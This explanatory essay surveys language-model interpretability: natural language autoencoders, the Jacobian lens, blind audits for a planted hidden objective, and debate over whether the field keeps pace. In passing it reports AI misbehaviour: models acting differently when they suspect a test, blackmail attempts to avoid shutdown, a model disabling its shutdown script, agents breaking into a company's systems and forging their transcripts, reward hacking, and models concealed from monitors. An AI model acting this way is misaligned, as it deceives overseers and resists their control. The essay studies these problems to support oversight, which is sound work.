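Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' main method, the natural language autoencoder (NLA), works without a question. It uses two copies of the model under study. The first, the verbaliser, receives one activation and describes it in a few short paragraphs. The second, the reconstructor, rebuilds the activation from the description alone. The researchers train both copies to make the rebuilt activation as close as possible to the original. An NLA resembles an SAE, but with text in place of the list of features.

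They score an NLA by the fraction of variance it explains:

score = 1 − (average squared error) / (average squared error from always guessing the mean activation)

If guessing the mean gives an error of 0.5 and the NLA's error is 0.15, the score is 1 − 0.15/0.5 = 0.7. The NLAs for three Claude models scored between 0.6 and 0.8.

This training doesn't reward descriptions for being true or even readable, so the two networks could in principle develop a private code. In some early experiments, the descriptions turned into garbled text while the score went up. To prevent this, the researchers first trained the verbaliser to imitate summaries written by another Claude model. They then tested for a code by paraphrasing the finished NLA's descriptions, shuffling their order and translating them into French. The score dropped only slightly, so the reconstructor was mostly relying on the words' ordinary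 meanings.

The descriptions still contain many false statements. For example, the NLA correctly identified the general theme of a text about Korean historical records, but wrongly described the text as mentioning the *Joseon Wangjo Sillok*, a real chronicle. The rate of such errors stayed about the same throughout training, even as the score improved. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that broad themes were more often true than specific details, and that claims which recurred at several nearby tokens were more reliable than those that appeared only once.

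They could check those claims against the text, but nobody can look up whether a model "suspects a trick". Researchers can instead edit the description and see whether the model's behaviour changes to match. The researchers returned to the poem about the carrot, this time with Claude Opus 4.6. They changed "rabbit" to "mouse" throughout the NLA's description, along with related words, and had the reconstructor turn the original and edited descriptions into activations. Pushing the model's own activation in the direction of the difference could make it end its line with "mouse" or "house", but this worked only about half the time, and some of the lines were odd.

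NLAs have been most useful for suggesting where to look. Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in Russian or another language. Their descriptions of the model's activity mentioned Russian long before the model wrote any, and in one case before the user mentioned vodka. The researchers therefore suspected the training data, and found prompts there that somebody had translated into English without translating the answers. Some details in the descriptions were false, but this didn't matter because the faulty data confirmed the main idea.

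NLAs need a lot of compute, which limits their use. An NLA writes about 500 tokens for every activation it describes, so running it on every token becomes impractical beyond about ten thousand tokens. AI agents that work for hours can easily produce more than that.

### The Jacobian lens

In July 2026, Anthropic introduced the Jacobian lens in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. The lens measures which words an activation makes the model more likely to output, either immediately or later. It doesn't use a second language model to interpret the activation, so there is no second model that could make up an explanation.

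Suppose researchers change an activation *h* in a middle layer very slightly. The change passes through the later layers and alters the final layer's activations, *h*_final, at that token and the ones after it. A table of these effects is called a Jacobian. The researchers average it over many positions in a thousand passages:

*J* = average of ∂*h*_final / ∂*h*

To read a new activation, researchers multiply it by *J* and apply the model's usual last step, which gives every token in its vocabulary a score. The highest-scoring tokens are the readout. Averaging picks out what an activation generally inclines the model to say, rather than its effect in one passage.

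For the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the lens showed "spider" in the middle layers, although the word appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the researchers swapped the amounts of "spider" and "ant" in the activations, changing nothing else, the model's answer changed from 8 to 6. Across 50 such prompts, the swap produced the expected new answer 54 per cent of the time for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70 per cent for the larger Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

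The lens can also show several steps in order. When Opus 4.5 calculated (4 + 17) × 2 + 7 without writing anything down, 21 reached the top of the readout first, then 42 in later layers, and finally 49.

The lens can read only a small part of an activation, never more than about a tenth of the variance, but that part has a large effect on what the model reports. In one experiment, the researchers asked Sonnet 4.5 to think of an item in a category, such as sports, and then name it. They split each concept's representation into the part that the lens reads and the rest. Swapping the part that the lens reads for another concept's put the new concept among the model's top five answers 59 per cent of the time, while swapping the rest did so only 5 per cent. Scores like the NLA's should therefore be read with caution, because a description that explains 80 per cent of the variance could, in principle,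 leave out the part that most affects what the model reports.

The lens misses much of what a model does. The researchers swapped "Spanish" for "French" while Sonnet 4.5 read a Spanish passage. When asked for a famous author in the passage's language, the model named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. The researchers acknowledge that the lens might also miss misbehaviour that a model has practised enough.

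The readouts are also crude. Each entry is a single token, so "prompt injection" (an attempt to hijack a model with hidden instructions) shows up as two separate words. A list containing "spider", "legs" and "eight" doesn't show how the three are related. Some readouts make no sense to anyone, and those from the first third of the model's layers are mostly noise.

A single word from the lens is easy to overinterpret. In one test of Opus 4.6, a tool returned a wrong answer and the model gave the right one without mentioning the discrepancy. The lens showed "hiding" as the model called the tool. This is not clear evidence of a plan to deceive, because the tool had not yet returned an answer to cover up, and the model's instructions had described tool results as private. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues examined what seems to be the same kind of case, in which the tool returned 492 and the model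 reported 491. Their NLA and a circuit diagram both suggested that the model had worked out 491 before it used the tool and then relied on its own answer. References to deception appeared only as the model wrote the answer, so the researchers concluded that it had noticed the discrepancy and had not planned to deceive.

Outsiders have had mixed results with the lens. *J-Lens a failed replication on GPT-2* compares it with the logit lens, an older method that skips the averaging and applies the model's last step directly to a middle layer. On two versions of GPT-2, a model from 2019, the older method did better at every layer but one. GPT-2 is tiny by current standards and may lack the structure the Jacobian lens relies on, but the result is a reason not to assume the lens works on every model. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, report that some positions are noisy enough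 to corrupt the average. Their revised version groups similar activations, calculates a Jacobian for each group and mostly discards the groups that give poor readouts. In their preliminary tests, it revealed intermediate steps more reliably than the original.

### Searching for a hidden objective

All these methods look better on examples their inventors chose. A blind audit is a fairer test, because the people using the tools don't know what they are supposed to find.

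In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic ran a blind test of whether researchers could find a model's hidden objective. They trained a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku on invented documents about 52 supposed biases in reward models, the systems that score a model's answers during training. One was a preference for recipes that include chocolate. They then trained the model to exploit most of these biases and to conceal this. Four teams investigated the model without knowing how it had been trained. Three found the hidden objective using sparse autoencoders (SAEs), searches of the training data and conversations with the model, but the fourth, which could only talk to the model, did not find it.

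It is hard to say how much interpretability helped, because the successful teams could also search the training data. Later experiments that used AI agents as auditors strengthened this doubt. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that the agents succeeded with an SAE trained on the same data as the model, but failed with one trained without the invented documents. The first SAE may have been little more than an indirect way to search for those documents.

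They therefore trained both an SAE and an NLA on general text only and gave them to a new set of agents. Agents with the NLA could identify the root cause without access to the training data, which earlier tools had not reliably allowed. In a typical success, the agent got the model to put chocolate in a recipe, then found descriptions of this as a known reward-model bias. The SAE didn't reliably help. It revealed individual biases but not what connected them.

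The choice of layer mattered. Text from an NLA trained just before the middle of the model mentioned reward models, while text from one trained two-thirds of the way through mentioned only specific biases. Auditors of an ordinary model wouldn't know in advance which layer to pick. The simplest method was to search the training data. Agents that could search only the early training data often found the invented documents almost immediately, and the NLA didn't help them.

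Using the Jacobian lens, researchers found traces of the same objective with very little effort. The words "reward" and "bias" appeared among the lens's top 25 words as the model began to answer ordinary questions, including "What is 17 times 23?" Neither word appeared for a comparison model without the objective. But these researchers already knew which two words to look for, unlike the teams in the blind audit.

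It is also unclear how well any of this applies to objectives that nobody gave a model on purpose. Marks and colleagues' model learned its objective from documents describing it in plain English, so it may have learned unusually clear words for what it was doing.

### A test that the model recognised

Internal evidence has also changed how researchers interpret a safety test of Claude Sonnet 4.5, a released model. In the test, the model works as an assistant with access to a company's email. It learns that an executive is having an affair and plans to shut the model down that day. The test measures whether the model will blackmail the executive.

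Sonnet 4.5 never tried blackmail in 180 attempts. By the usual statistical rule, that would give 95 per cent confidence that the true rate is below about 1.7 per cent. But the Jacobian lens showed "fake" and "fictional" while the model was still reading the emails. The researchers listed 28 such words and word fragments, removed the matching directions from the model's activations, and ran the test again. The share of attempts in which the model said it was being tested fell from 71 to 3 per cent, and the model tried blackmail in 13 of 180 attempts, or about 7 per cent.

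The original result therefore showed only that the model almost never blackmails anyone when it can tell that the situation is staged. The new result is only partly alarming, since the model still refused in the great majority of cases and often explained that blackmail is wrong. The 7 per cent figure is also not a good estimate of what would happen in a real company, because removing 28 directions may have affected the model's judgement in other ways.

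In this case, a careful reader of the model's written reasoning would have been suspicious anyway, because the model usually wrote that it was being tested. Tests in which the model doesn't write this are more worrying. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran an NLA on Opus 4.6's responses in 16 evaluations and looked for signs that the model suspected a test. In ten of the evaluations, they found such signs in more than 5 per cent of responses, and in seven of those ten the model never mentioned a test. They also found signs in 4 per cent of ordinary programming sessions, but the two sessions responsible were about designing evaluations.

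To check that the NLA was measuring something real, the researchers made the test prompts more realistic, and the signs of suspicion generally became rarer. They also pushed the model's activations towards or away from the idea of being tested, and the signs became more or less common accordingly. But the percentages don't measure how strongly the model suspects a test. On the blackmail test, the NLA found suspicion less often than the model stated it outright, apparently because the researchers sampled only 50 tokens from each long response and missed the relevant ones.

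## Is interpretability keeping pace with AI?

In April 2025 Amodei said he wanted interpretability to work like a medical scan, giving researchers a good chance of finding a wide range of problems in a new model, including any tendency to lie or seek power. He said he would "bet strongly" on a reliable "MRI for AI" within five to ten years, and that Anthropic aimed to detect most model problems reliably by 2027. He worried that the scan would come too late, because AI equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive as soon as 2026 or 2027.

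So far, the worry looks more justified than the goal. In an earlier essay, Amodei described such AI as smarter than a Nobel prizewinner in most relevant fields. AI arguably reached that level in mathematics in 2026, though that summer OpenAI's staff still had to step in on many of their agents' longer tasks.

The five-to-ten-year forecast comes due between 2030 and 2035. Anthropic has at most 13 months left to meet its 2027 goal and will probably miss it, although success is hard to define because nobody has a complete list of any model's problems. In 2025 Amodei guessed that even a small model might contain a billion concepts, over 30 times as many as researchers had found in Claude 3 Sonnet. In September 2026 he was still hoping for another year or two of focused work.

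### Why two leading teams changed course

Amodei expected the scan to come from mechanistic interpretability, in which researchers try to reverse-engineer a network by finding its parts and working out how they combine. Two of the field's best-known teams have since stopped making a complete account of a network their main aim.

Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced a change of approach in December 2025, in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025). The team now starts from a practical safety problem, finds a task on today's models that can stand in for it, and tries the simplest methods first. It was disappointed by how little ambitious interpretability work had achieved, including its own. It also found that most existing techniques struggle with large models that reason at length and use tools, which are the models people most need to understand.

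Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) were a large part of the disappointment. Nanda and colleagues spent much of 2024 on them, and judged progress by how accurately an SAE could rebuild activations from a few features. The error went down, but it never came close to zero, and nobody knew how to interpret what remained. They think they would have learned much faster by testing SAEs on useful tasks from the start.

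Another obstacle is self-repair. When researchers switch off one part of a network to see what it does, other parts may compensate, making the first part look less important than it is.

The team's favourite example of the new approach comes from Anthropic. Claude Sonnet 4.5 never misbehaved on Anthropic's existing alignment tests because it could recognise them, as it did the blackmail test. Researchers compared the model's activations on a single pair of prompts to find a direction that represented being tested. When they subtracted that direction, the model misbehaved about 8 per cent of the time. SAEs did no better than this simple method. Nanda (2025) also uses this result in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* to argue for testing methods on concrete tasks.

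Sometimes the team could explain a model's behaviour without examining its internals. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model, occasionally disabled a script that was going to shut it down before it had finished a set of mathematics problems. Its chain of thought suggested that two conflicting instructions had confused it, although the behaviour looked like self-preservation. When the team added an instruction that shutdown took absolute precedence, the model always complied. The investigation was quick and convincing, but it relied on Gemini writing down its reasoning, and newer models such as Astra write down less of theirs.

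Anthropic's interpretability team explained its own change in priorities a year later, in *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026). The team says it used to focus on fully understanding networks by decomposing them into interpretable components. It now does more work that should help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, and more research that describes models at other levels of abstraction.

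Lindsey emphasizes the demand for interpretability. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, so monitors that read only text may catch less. Anthropic also has to explain incidents in which models have attacked real systems or tried to cover up forbidden actions, and those investigations often depend on what the model was "thinking" at the time. Because alignment training often generalises poorly, the team also wants to predict what a given kind of training will do.

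### A retreat, or a field becoming useful

Decent evidence supports the favorable interpretation of these changes. *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026), from the interpretability company Goodfire, reports a clear internal signal when a model reward hacks, or cheats to get a high score. Goodfire built probes that detect this signal efficiently enough to monitor models in real time, whereas an NLA becomes impractical on long transcripts.

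The less flattering reading is that researchers have stopped trying to understand AI. One commenter on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* complains that "everyone sure seems to have given up", though mainly about other parts of AI safety. The commenter thinks the most important discoveries come from curiosity, and that Newton and Darwin could not have predicted how their theories would change the world. The DeepMind team accepts that this might be true and wants some of the field to work that way, but thinks too many researchers already do, because they enjoy it.

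*The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* argues that researchers judge methods that look inside a model against methods that don't, even though looking inside takes extra resources. Under this standard, the paper argues, work survives if it outperforms the less resource-intensive methods, whether or not anyone understands more as a result.

The change seems clearly good for a developer who needs to catch a cheating model next month. But it is a retreat from the more ambitious goal of understanding advanced AI, and a well-informed one, since the DeepMind researchers had spent years pursuing that goal.

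Interpretability also isn't useful everywhere yet. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, investigators from two research groups, METR and Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI working from about 1,300 transcripts and the agents' message board. Henry (2026), in *Unread, Not Unreadable*, searched METR's 91-page report for "activation", "interpretability" and "mechanistic" and found none of these words. METR had no access to the main model involved, and OpenAI said its own researchers had none either.

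The transcripts were imperfect evidence, because the agents had studied how to edit them. METR found small successful forgeries in about 7 per cent of those it evaluated. Agents would presumably find it harder to forge a record of their own activations. But Henry acknowledges that the tools for reading such a long episode are at an early stage, and OpenAI says its current monitoring of written reasoning, which wasn't running at the time, would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in.

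### The sceptics

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, and the writer Laura Hiscott argued in a May 2025 essay, *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, that fully understanding AI models was never a realistic aim. Their argument, like Yampolskiy's, relies partly on the difficulty of compressing a model into a short explanation. If a short list of mechanisms could do the model's job, they reason, programmers might not have needed a neural network.

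Hendrycks and Hiscott also point to the field's record, including a study by DeepMind researchers of how Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, picks the right letter in multiple-choice questions. The researchers found a plausible explanation, but it turned out to be only partial when they replaced A, B, C and D with random letters. Hendrycks and Hiscott would rather work from the top down, finding broad patterns of activations that go with something like honesty and learning to control them, much as psychologists study people without tracing every neuron.

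In a comment on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, someone who appears to be Hendrycks calls the outcome "entirely foreseeable". But an incomplete explanation could still be good enough. The two sides are also fairly close in practice now, since the steering and probes that DeepMind's team recommends are much like what Hendrycks and Hiscott wanted.

Neel Nanda, who leads the DeepMind team, made a narrower argument that same month in *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI*. Certifying a model as honest requires showing that deception is absent, but every current tool leaves part of the model unexplained, and the deception could be there. Finding no deceptive plan is therefore only weak evidence of honesty, though finding one would be strong evidence of deception. A sufficiently capable model might also learn to defeat the tools.

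Nanda still wants interpretability as one safeguard among several. How much it adds depends on whether the safeguards fail in the same cases. If a monitor that reads the chain of thought misses 20 per cent of bad actions, a probe misses 30 per cent, and their failures are independent, together they miss 6 per cent. If the probe misses everything that the monitor misses, together they still miss 20 per cent. There is some reason to hope that a probe would catch some of what the monitor misses, since a model that leaves something out of its written reasoning may still represent it in its activations.

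Nanda was gloomier about the original aim in an interview for the podcast 80,000 Hours. Wiblin, the host, reports that Nanda now considers the most ambitious vision probably dead. *Interview Neel Nanda on the race to read AI minds* quotes Nanda as saying that the idea of fully understanding a model "hasn't really panned out", and that he sees no realistic way to get the robust guarantees some people want.

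### The people still trying to understand everything

Others are still trying to reverse-engineer neural networks. *Reverse engineering*, part of a survey of AI safety research, estimates that the equivalent of 100 to 200 people work on this full-time.

Nick Cammarata, now at Goodfire, may be the most optimistic of them. Early on, interpretability moved from studying neurons to training sparse autoencoders because neurons seemed to mix unrelated concepts. Cammarata and Chris Olah found the circuit that first persuaded many people of this, in which an image model seemed to store information about cars in neurons that detect dogs. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata writes that he now thinks they misread the circuit, since nothing later in the network extracts the car information from those neurons.

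On this view, a neuron that seems to detect several unrelated things usually began by detecting one thing and then came to detect related ones. For example, a neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Watching the neuron during training would explain a combination that would baffle someone who saw only the finished neuron.

In 2023 a project that Cammarata started at OpenAI found about 1.7 per cent of a language model's neurons interpretable. In preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, a much newer open model, Cammarata estimates that roughly 90 per cent have one main function, about 7 per cent have two related functions, and 2 to 4 per cent remain unexplained. These are shares of "poles" rather than whole neurons, since a neuron's positive and negative values can mean different things. If these estimates hold up, researchers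 could study a model's neurons directly and avoid the errors that an SAE introduces.

The models, tools and standards all changed between the 1.7 and 90 per cent figures, so the jump doesn't measure progress. Cammarata says the new figure depends on where one sets the threshold for "one thing". Qwen3-32B has about 1.6 million neurons, so even 2 per cent of them would be over 30,000. Someone who knows what each neuron responds to may still be unable to predict what they will all do together.

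Outside reactions have been interested but cautious. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) cites a supporting result from Goodfire, that removing the weakest 92 per cent of neuron activations in one kind of model raised its prediction error by only 2.9 per cent. But nobody outside the leading companies knows whether such findings apply to those companies' unpublished designs. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* reports that OpenAI has discussed buying Goodfire or working with it, and that Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, took a particular interest in Cammarata's work.

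In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026), researchers in Anthropic's fellowship programme, tested neurons on practical tasks. Neurons detected harmful text better than a keyword search but usually less well than a classifier trained on labelled examples, so a classifier is usually still the better tool when people know exactly what they are looking for. Neurons could steer a model about as well as trained methods. The researchers also used them to help show that most of the "unlearning" techniques tested, which are supposed to delete dangerous knowledge, seem only to hide it.

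The Alignment Research Center, a non-profit, has an even more ambitious goal. In *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, Winer (2026) hopes to use the structure a model has learned to estimate how often it will fail catastrophically, without having to see it fail. Researchers would detect that structure as training adds it, estimate the failure rate from it, and then train the model to lower the estimate.

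Suppose a system causes a disaster only when two independent checks inside it fail together, and each fails once in 10,000 uses. Disasters then happen once in 100 million uses. Confirming this by testing the whole system would take about 300 million runs without a disaster. Someone who knew the structure could instead measure each check separately, with tens of thousands of runs, and multiply the results. Real networks don't come with labelled, independent checks, and Winer presents the full plan as something the group hopes for. If it succeeded, it would answer Nanda's objection directly by quantifying what researchers had not observed.

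### Letting AI do the interpreting

People can't label a million neurons by hand, so AI systems already do much of this work. In the 2023 OpenAI project, GPT-4 explained the neurons of GPT-2, a much smaller model, in a way that researchers could score:

1. GPT-4 read some passages, along with the neuron's activation at each token, and wrote a short explanation of what the neuron responds to.
2. Using only that explanation, GPT-4 predicted the neuron's activations on other passages.
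3. The researchers compared the predictions with the real activations.

Most of the explanations scored badly, but AI systems have since begun to carry out whole investigations. In July 2025 Anthropic reported on an agent that tried to find the hidden objective from its blind audit, which involved chocolate in recipes. The agent could talk to the model and use interpretability tools, and it found the root cause in 13 per cent of its attempts. The success rate rose to 42 per cent when another agent pooled the findings of many attempts. In 2026, agents with an NLA could also find the root cause without searching the training data. Shone and Dunlap had a Claude agent choose which neurons to use as detectors, so that nobody had to read through a lot of descriptions to do it.

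This looks circular, because people would be trusting one system they don't understand to explain another. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* warns that a model that puts activations into words may invent the thoughts people want to monitor.

Researchers can sometimes check an AI's explanation of another model without having to understand or trust the AI that produced it. For example, they can compare GPT-4's prediction of a neuron's activity with the neuron's actual activity. They can also check whether a hidden objective has been correctly identified if they planted it themselves. They can't do this for an ordinary model, because nobody knows whether it has an objective of its own or what that objective would be.

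An explanation can also score well and still miss something important. If a neuron responds to dates and to one secret phrase that turns up once in a million passages, the explanation "this neuron detects dates" will score almost perfectly. People could check a sample of explanations by hand, but if they checked 3,000 of Qwen3-32B's neurons at random and found no mistakes, about 1,600 of the remaining explanations could still be wrong, and a deceptive interpreter would need only a few.

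Another option is to use an older, weaker model as the interpreter, because people have more experience with it and it is less able to deceive them. In *A Mechanistic Explanation for Why You Should Do Automated Interpretabiltiy*, tsogt argues that weaker models can interpret stronger ones because models converge on similar representations. But the evidence for convergence is mostly about broad categories. A weak interpreter would be most likely to fail on the ideas that only the stronger model has.

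### Measuring the gap

"Keeping pace" needs a measure, and the most direct one would be how much of a model's behaviour researchers can predict in advance. Before a release, one team could predict what the model will do in several hundred new situations, using its activations as well as its past behaviour. A second team would see only the past behaviour. If the teams are right a share *p* and a share *b* of the time, the benefit of looking inside is

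(*p* − *b*) / (1 − *b*)

If looking inside a model raises the score from 80 to 85 per cent, the error rate falls from 20 to 15 per cent, so a quarter of the errors are removed. Interpretability would be keeping pace if this fraction held steady or rose from one frontier model to the next. No developer seems to publish it.

Another measure is the time between a model's release and an adequate account of how it works. The best available case is InceptionV1, an image model released in 2014. Cammarata describes a retrained version with an improved design as the first non-trivial network that he feels he mostly understands. He reached that point twelve years after the original's release, and the model is tiny by today's standards.

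| Possible measure | Data so far |
|---|---|
| Behaviour predicted in advance | None for frontier models |
| Time from release to an adequate account | About 12 years for a modified InceptionV1; no frontier model has one |
| Prompts on which tracing gives satisfying insight | About a quarter in 2025, with no comparable later figure |
| Success in finding a planted objective | Three of four human teams; 13 per cent of single agent attempts, 42 per cent when pooled |
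| Mathematics a model can do without written reasoning | Problems that take people 3.6 minutes for Sol, 30.9 minutes for Astra |

The last row measures reasoning that a model doesn't write down. Only internal methods can reveal this reasoning, so the row indicates how much work interpretability has to do. The figure grew more than eightfold between two models, although Astra may have seen some of the problems before. No other row has comparable figures for successive frontier models. Interpretability tools are clearly better than they were in April 2025, but there is no sign that they improved eightfold, so interpretability is probably advancing but still falling behind.

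Audits would be the easiest of these to turn into a series of comparable measurements. A developer could plant the same dozen problems in a copy of each new frontier model and give outside auditors two weeks and access to its activations. A steady success rate would show that auditors were keeping up with planted problems. They might still be falling behind on problems that nobody planted, which are probably harder to find because no document in the training data describes them.

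## Does understanding come from time or from stronger models?

Pausing AI development would give researchers longer to study each model. If interpretability is falling behind because they lack time, this could help it catch up. But a pause would mostly postpone the most important discoveries if those depend on models that nobody has built yet.

### How long it takes to catch up

In the earlier example, whose numbers are all invented, a thorough study of a new model takes 18 months. If developers release a new model every six months, researchers finish three generations behind. Releasing one every 12 months reduces the gap to one and a half generations. If developers halt, researchers catch up in 18 months, but only on the model that was newest when the halt began.

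But researchers can reuse some of what they learned about earlier models. Let *s* be the share of their findings about one model that is also true of the next, and suppose that *s*² is still true after two generations, *s*³ after three, and so on. An account of the next model then takes 18 × (1 − *s*) months. The table shows how long researchers who always moved on to the latest model would need to first complete an account of a model while it was still the newest.

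| Findings that carry over to the next model | New model every 6 months | New model every 12 months | Halt |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Never | Never | 18 months |
| 50 per cent | Never | 45 months | 18 months |
| 80 per cent | 34 months | 22 months | 18 months |

Researchers catch up only if studying the next model takes less time than the gap between models. With six-month gaps, more than two-thirds of their findings have to carry over to the next model, and with 12-month gaps, more than one-third. Doubling the gap therefore matters most when the share that carries over is between one-third and two-thirds. A halt lets researchers catch up whatever the share is, but once development resumes, they fall behind again unless enough of what they learned applies to the new models.

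### Discoveries in old models

GPT-2 small came out in February 2019. The first detailed explanation of how it handles one kind of sentence came in November 2022, when Wang, Variengien and colleagues published *Interpretability in the Wild*. They studied sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to", which should end with "Mary", and traced the model's ability to complete them to 26 attention heads, the parts of a transformer that move information between words. Roughly, early heads detect that John appears twice, middle heads suppress the repeated name, and late heads copy the other name into the answer.

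The model had not changed in those years, and the explanation didn't depend on a stronger model. People had developed better methods and decided to study it. This is good evidence that time can produce understanding, but also that the process can be slow. Wang and colleagues reported remaining gaps in their explanation. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) returned to the same kind of sentence to study when GPT-2 small gets it wrong, which happens about one time in five.

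The table lists some of the main findings about particular models and how long after release they appeared.

| Model | Released | Finding | Time after release |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | February 2019 | How it picks the right name | 3 years 9 months |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 16 million features | 15 months |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | March 2024 | Over 30 million features | 2 months |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | November 2024 | The "Texas" step between Dallas and Austin | 5 months |
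| Qwen3-32B | April 2025 | About 90 per cent of neuron poles have one main function | 18 months |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | It behaves better when it recognises a test | Before release |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | It sometimes suspects a test without mentioning it | Before release |

The first results now arrive much sooner, partly because researchers can reuse methods developed on older models and because companies examine their own models before releasing them. But none of these findings comes close to adequately explaining a whole model. The gap for GPT-2 was nearly four years partly because hardly anyone was doing such work in 2019.

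Newer models can be easier to understand than older ones. When Cammarata first studied the image model InceptionV1, almost none of the neurons in its last layer made sense. In a version retrained with later design improvements, but with the same size and data, 99 to 100 per cent of them were easy to interpret. Engineers had made those improvements to help deep layers learn, and the gain in clarity was accidental. A ban on larger models would not have prevented this discovery, but a ban on new designs might have.

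### What needed stronger models

As Pachocki pointed out, researchers couldn't monitor written reasoning until models reasoned in words. Studies of introspection also depended on fairly strong models. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, which Anthropic published in October 2025, Jack Lindsey added the pattern for a concept to a model's activations and asked the model whether it noticed anything unusual. The most capable models he tested, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, generally did best, but even they detected the added concept only about a fifth of the time. If he had tested only much weaker models, he might have concluded that there was nothing to study.

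Stronger models also do things that researchers need to know about, such as suspecting that they are being tested. A model has to be fairly capable to tell a test from an ordinary conversation. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports signs that Claude suspected a test on 26 per cent of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a standard measure of programming ability, compared with less than 1 per cent of ordinary conversations.

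A third benefit is that stronger models can help interpret others, including older ones. In Anthropic's chocolate-recipe audit, AI agents found the planted objective 12 to 15 per cent of the time with an NLA, and less than 3 per cent of the time with other interpretability tools. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), agents experimented on the neurons of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and described each one in words. Another model could then use a neuron's description to predict with 95 per cent accuracy whether it would respond to a passage. However, the comparison passages were random text, so a judge who knew only that a neuron detects Colorado could have classified most of them easily.

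Testing these AI interpreters on old models can make them look better than they are, because they may be recalling published explanations rather than discovering them. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026), researchers asked GPT-5 about the GPT-2 circuit for names, and it recited the published explanation from memory, though it wrongly credited the work to Anthropic instead of a team from Redwood Research and the University of California, Berkeley.

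### A pause at GPT-4's level

The six-month pause proposed in the 2023 open letter would probably have taught people very little about how GPT-4 worked. It would have run from late March to late September, ending shortly before Anthropic published its first major study of sparse autoencoders. That study examined a model with a single layer. The model's median neuron scored 0 out of 14 on the researchers' scale, which Cammarata says meant the person rating it couldn't form any hypothesis about what the neuron did.

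Researchers would have learned much more from a halt at GPT-4's level that lasted until today. Developers could still have built Claude 3 Sonnet and probably Claude 3.5 Haiku, so researchers could have found the same features and traced the steps between Dallas and Austin. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also made NLAs work on Claude 3.5 Haiku, which suggests that researchers in 2024 mainly lacked the idea, not a stronger model to study. But they might have developed all these tools more slowly without newer AI systems to help with programming.

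If development had paused in 2023, researchers would have missed most of what now worries developers, including large groups of agents that attack real systems and models that suspect they are being tested but don't mention it. People had predicted long before 2023 that an AI might behave well only while someone was testing it. Researchers could have deliberately trained a small model to behave this way and practised detecting it. But they couldn't have learned how often ordinary training produces this behaviour in a more capable model.

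Most of the methods seem to have come with time, while stronger models seem to have provided most of the new behaviour to study. The argument for a pause is better than it was before, because researchers now have both methods for studying models and models that show some of the behaviour they fear.

In the halted world, only OpenAI could have examined GPT-4's activations. Everyone else would have had more time with smaller open models.

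### Whether findings carry over

Some tools carry over between models surprisingly well. Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Interpretability Is Not Model-Specific* on 110 pairs of models from five families, with 1 billion to 72 billion parameters. One of their tools was a "refusal direction", a pattern that makes a model refuse even harmless requests when added to its activations. They ran the same prompts through both models in a pair and calculated a linear map, a grid of weights that converts one model's activations into an estimate of the other's. They then used the map to translate the refusal direction from one model to the other.

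They measured success as

recovery = (*E*_carried − *E*₀) / (*E*_native − *E*₀)

where *E*_carried is the effect of the translated direction, *E*_native the effect of a direction found in the second model itself, and *E*₀ the result with neither. For example, suppose a model normally refuses no harmless requests, refuses 80 in 100 with its own direction, and refuses 43 with the translated one. The recovery is 43/80, or about 54 per cent.

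That was the average when Armstrong and colleagues based the map on ordinary questions. When they added 16 harmful and 16 harmless prompts, recovery rose to 102 per cent, so the translated direction worked about as well as the native one. A direction translated from a model with 1 billion parameters also worked in one with 70 billion. A map based only on grade-school mathematics problems recovered 2 per cent, and random directions recovered at most 1 per cent.

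The choice of prompts matters because a map can translate only the kinds of variation that appear in its examples. If activations have two numbers and only the first varies in the examples, the map can't translate changes in the second. Suppose the tool is the direction (3, 4), which has length 5. The examples cover only (3, 0), which has length 3, so the coverage is 3/5. Adding prompts that vary the second number would cover the rest.

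This is a serious limitation for safety. People can easily add 16 harmful requests because they know what those look like, but they don't know which prompts would bring out a kind of deception that only the next model is capable of. Armstrong and colleagues also describe another researcher's earlier attempt to transfer a "misalignment" direction across four model families. The transferred direction changed behaviour about as much as random directions did.

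All 11 models in the experiment are ordinary transformers from around 2023 and 2024. The experiment therefore shows that tools can carry over between models of different sizes and from different companies, but it gives little evidence about later generations or new designs. Translating a tool also requires access to the new model's activations. Translating a refusal direction saves hardly any work, because researchers can easily find one from scratch with the same prompts. Translating the other tools, which detected correct answers and positive reviews, would save more because researchers would not have to label examples for the new model.

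Explanations of how a model reasons may carry over to other models less well than these tools. *Convergence Without Understanding* compares 16 models on 800 reasoning problems and divides each model's layers at the point where its activations first reveal whether it will answer correctly. Similarity between models averaged 0.875 before that point and 0.274 after it. Such similarity scores tend to be too high, so the low one is more informative. What researchers learn about how one model reads a question may well apply to the next model, but what they learn about how it produces an answer is less likely to.

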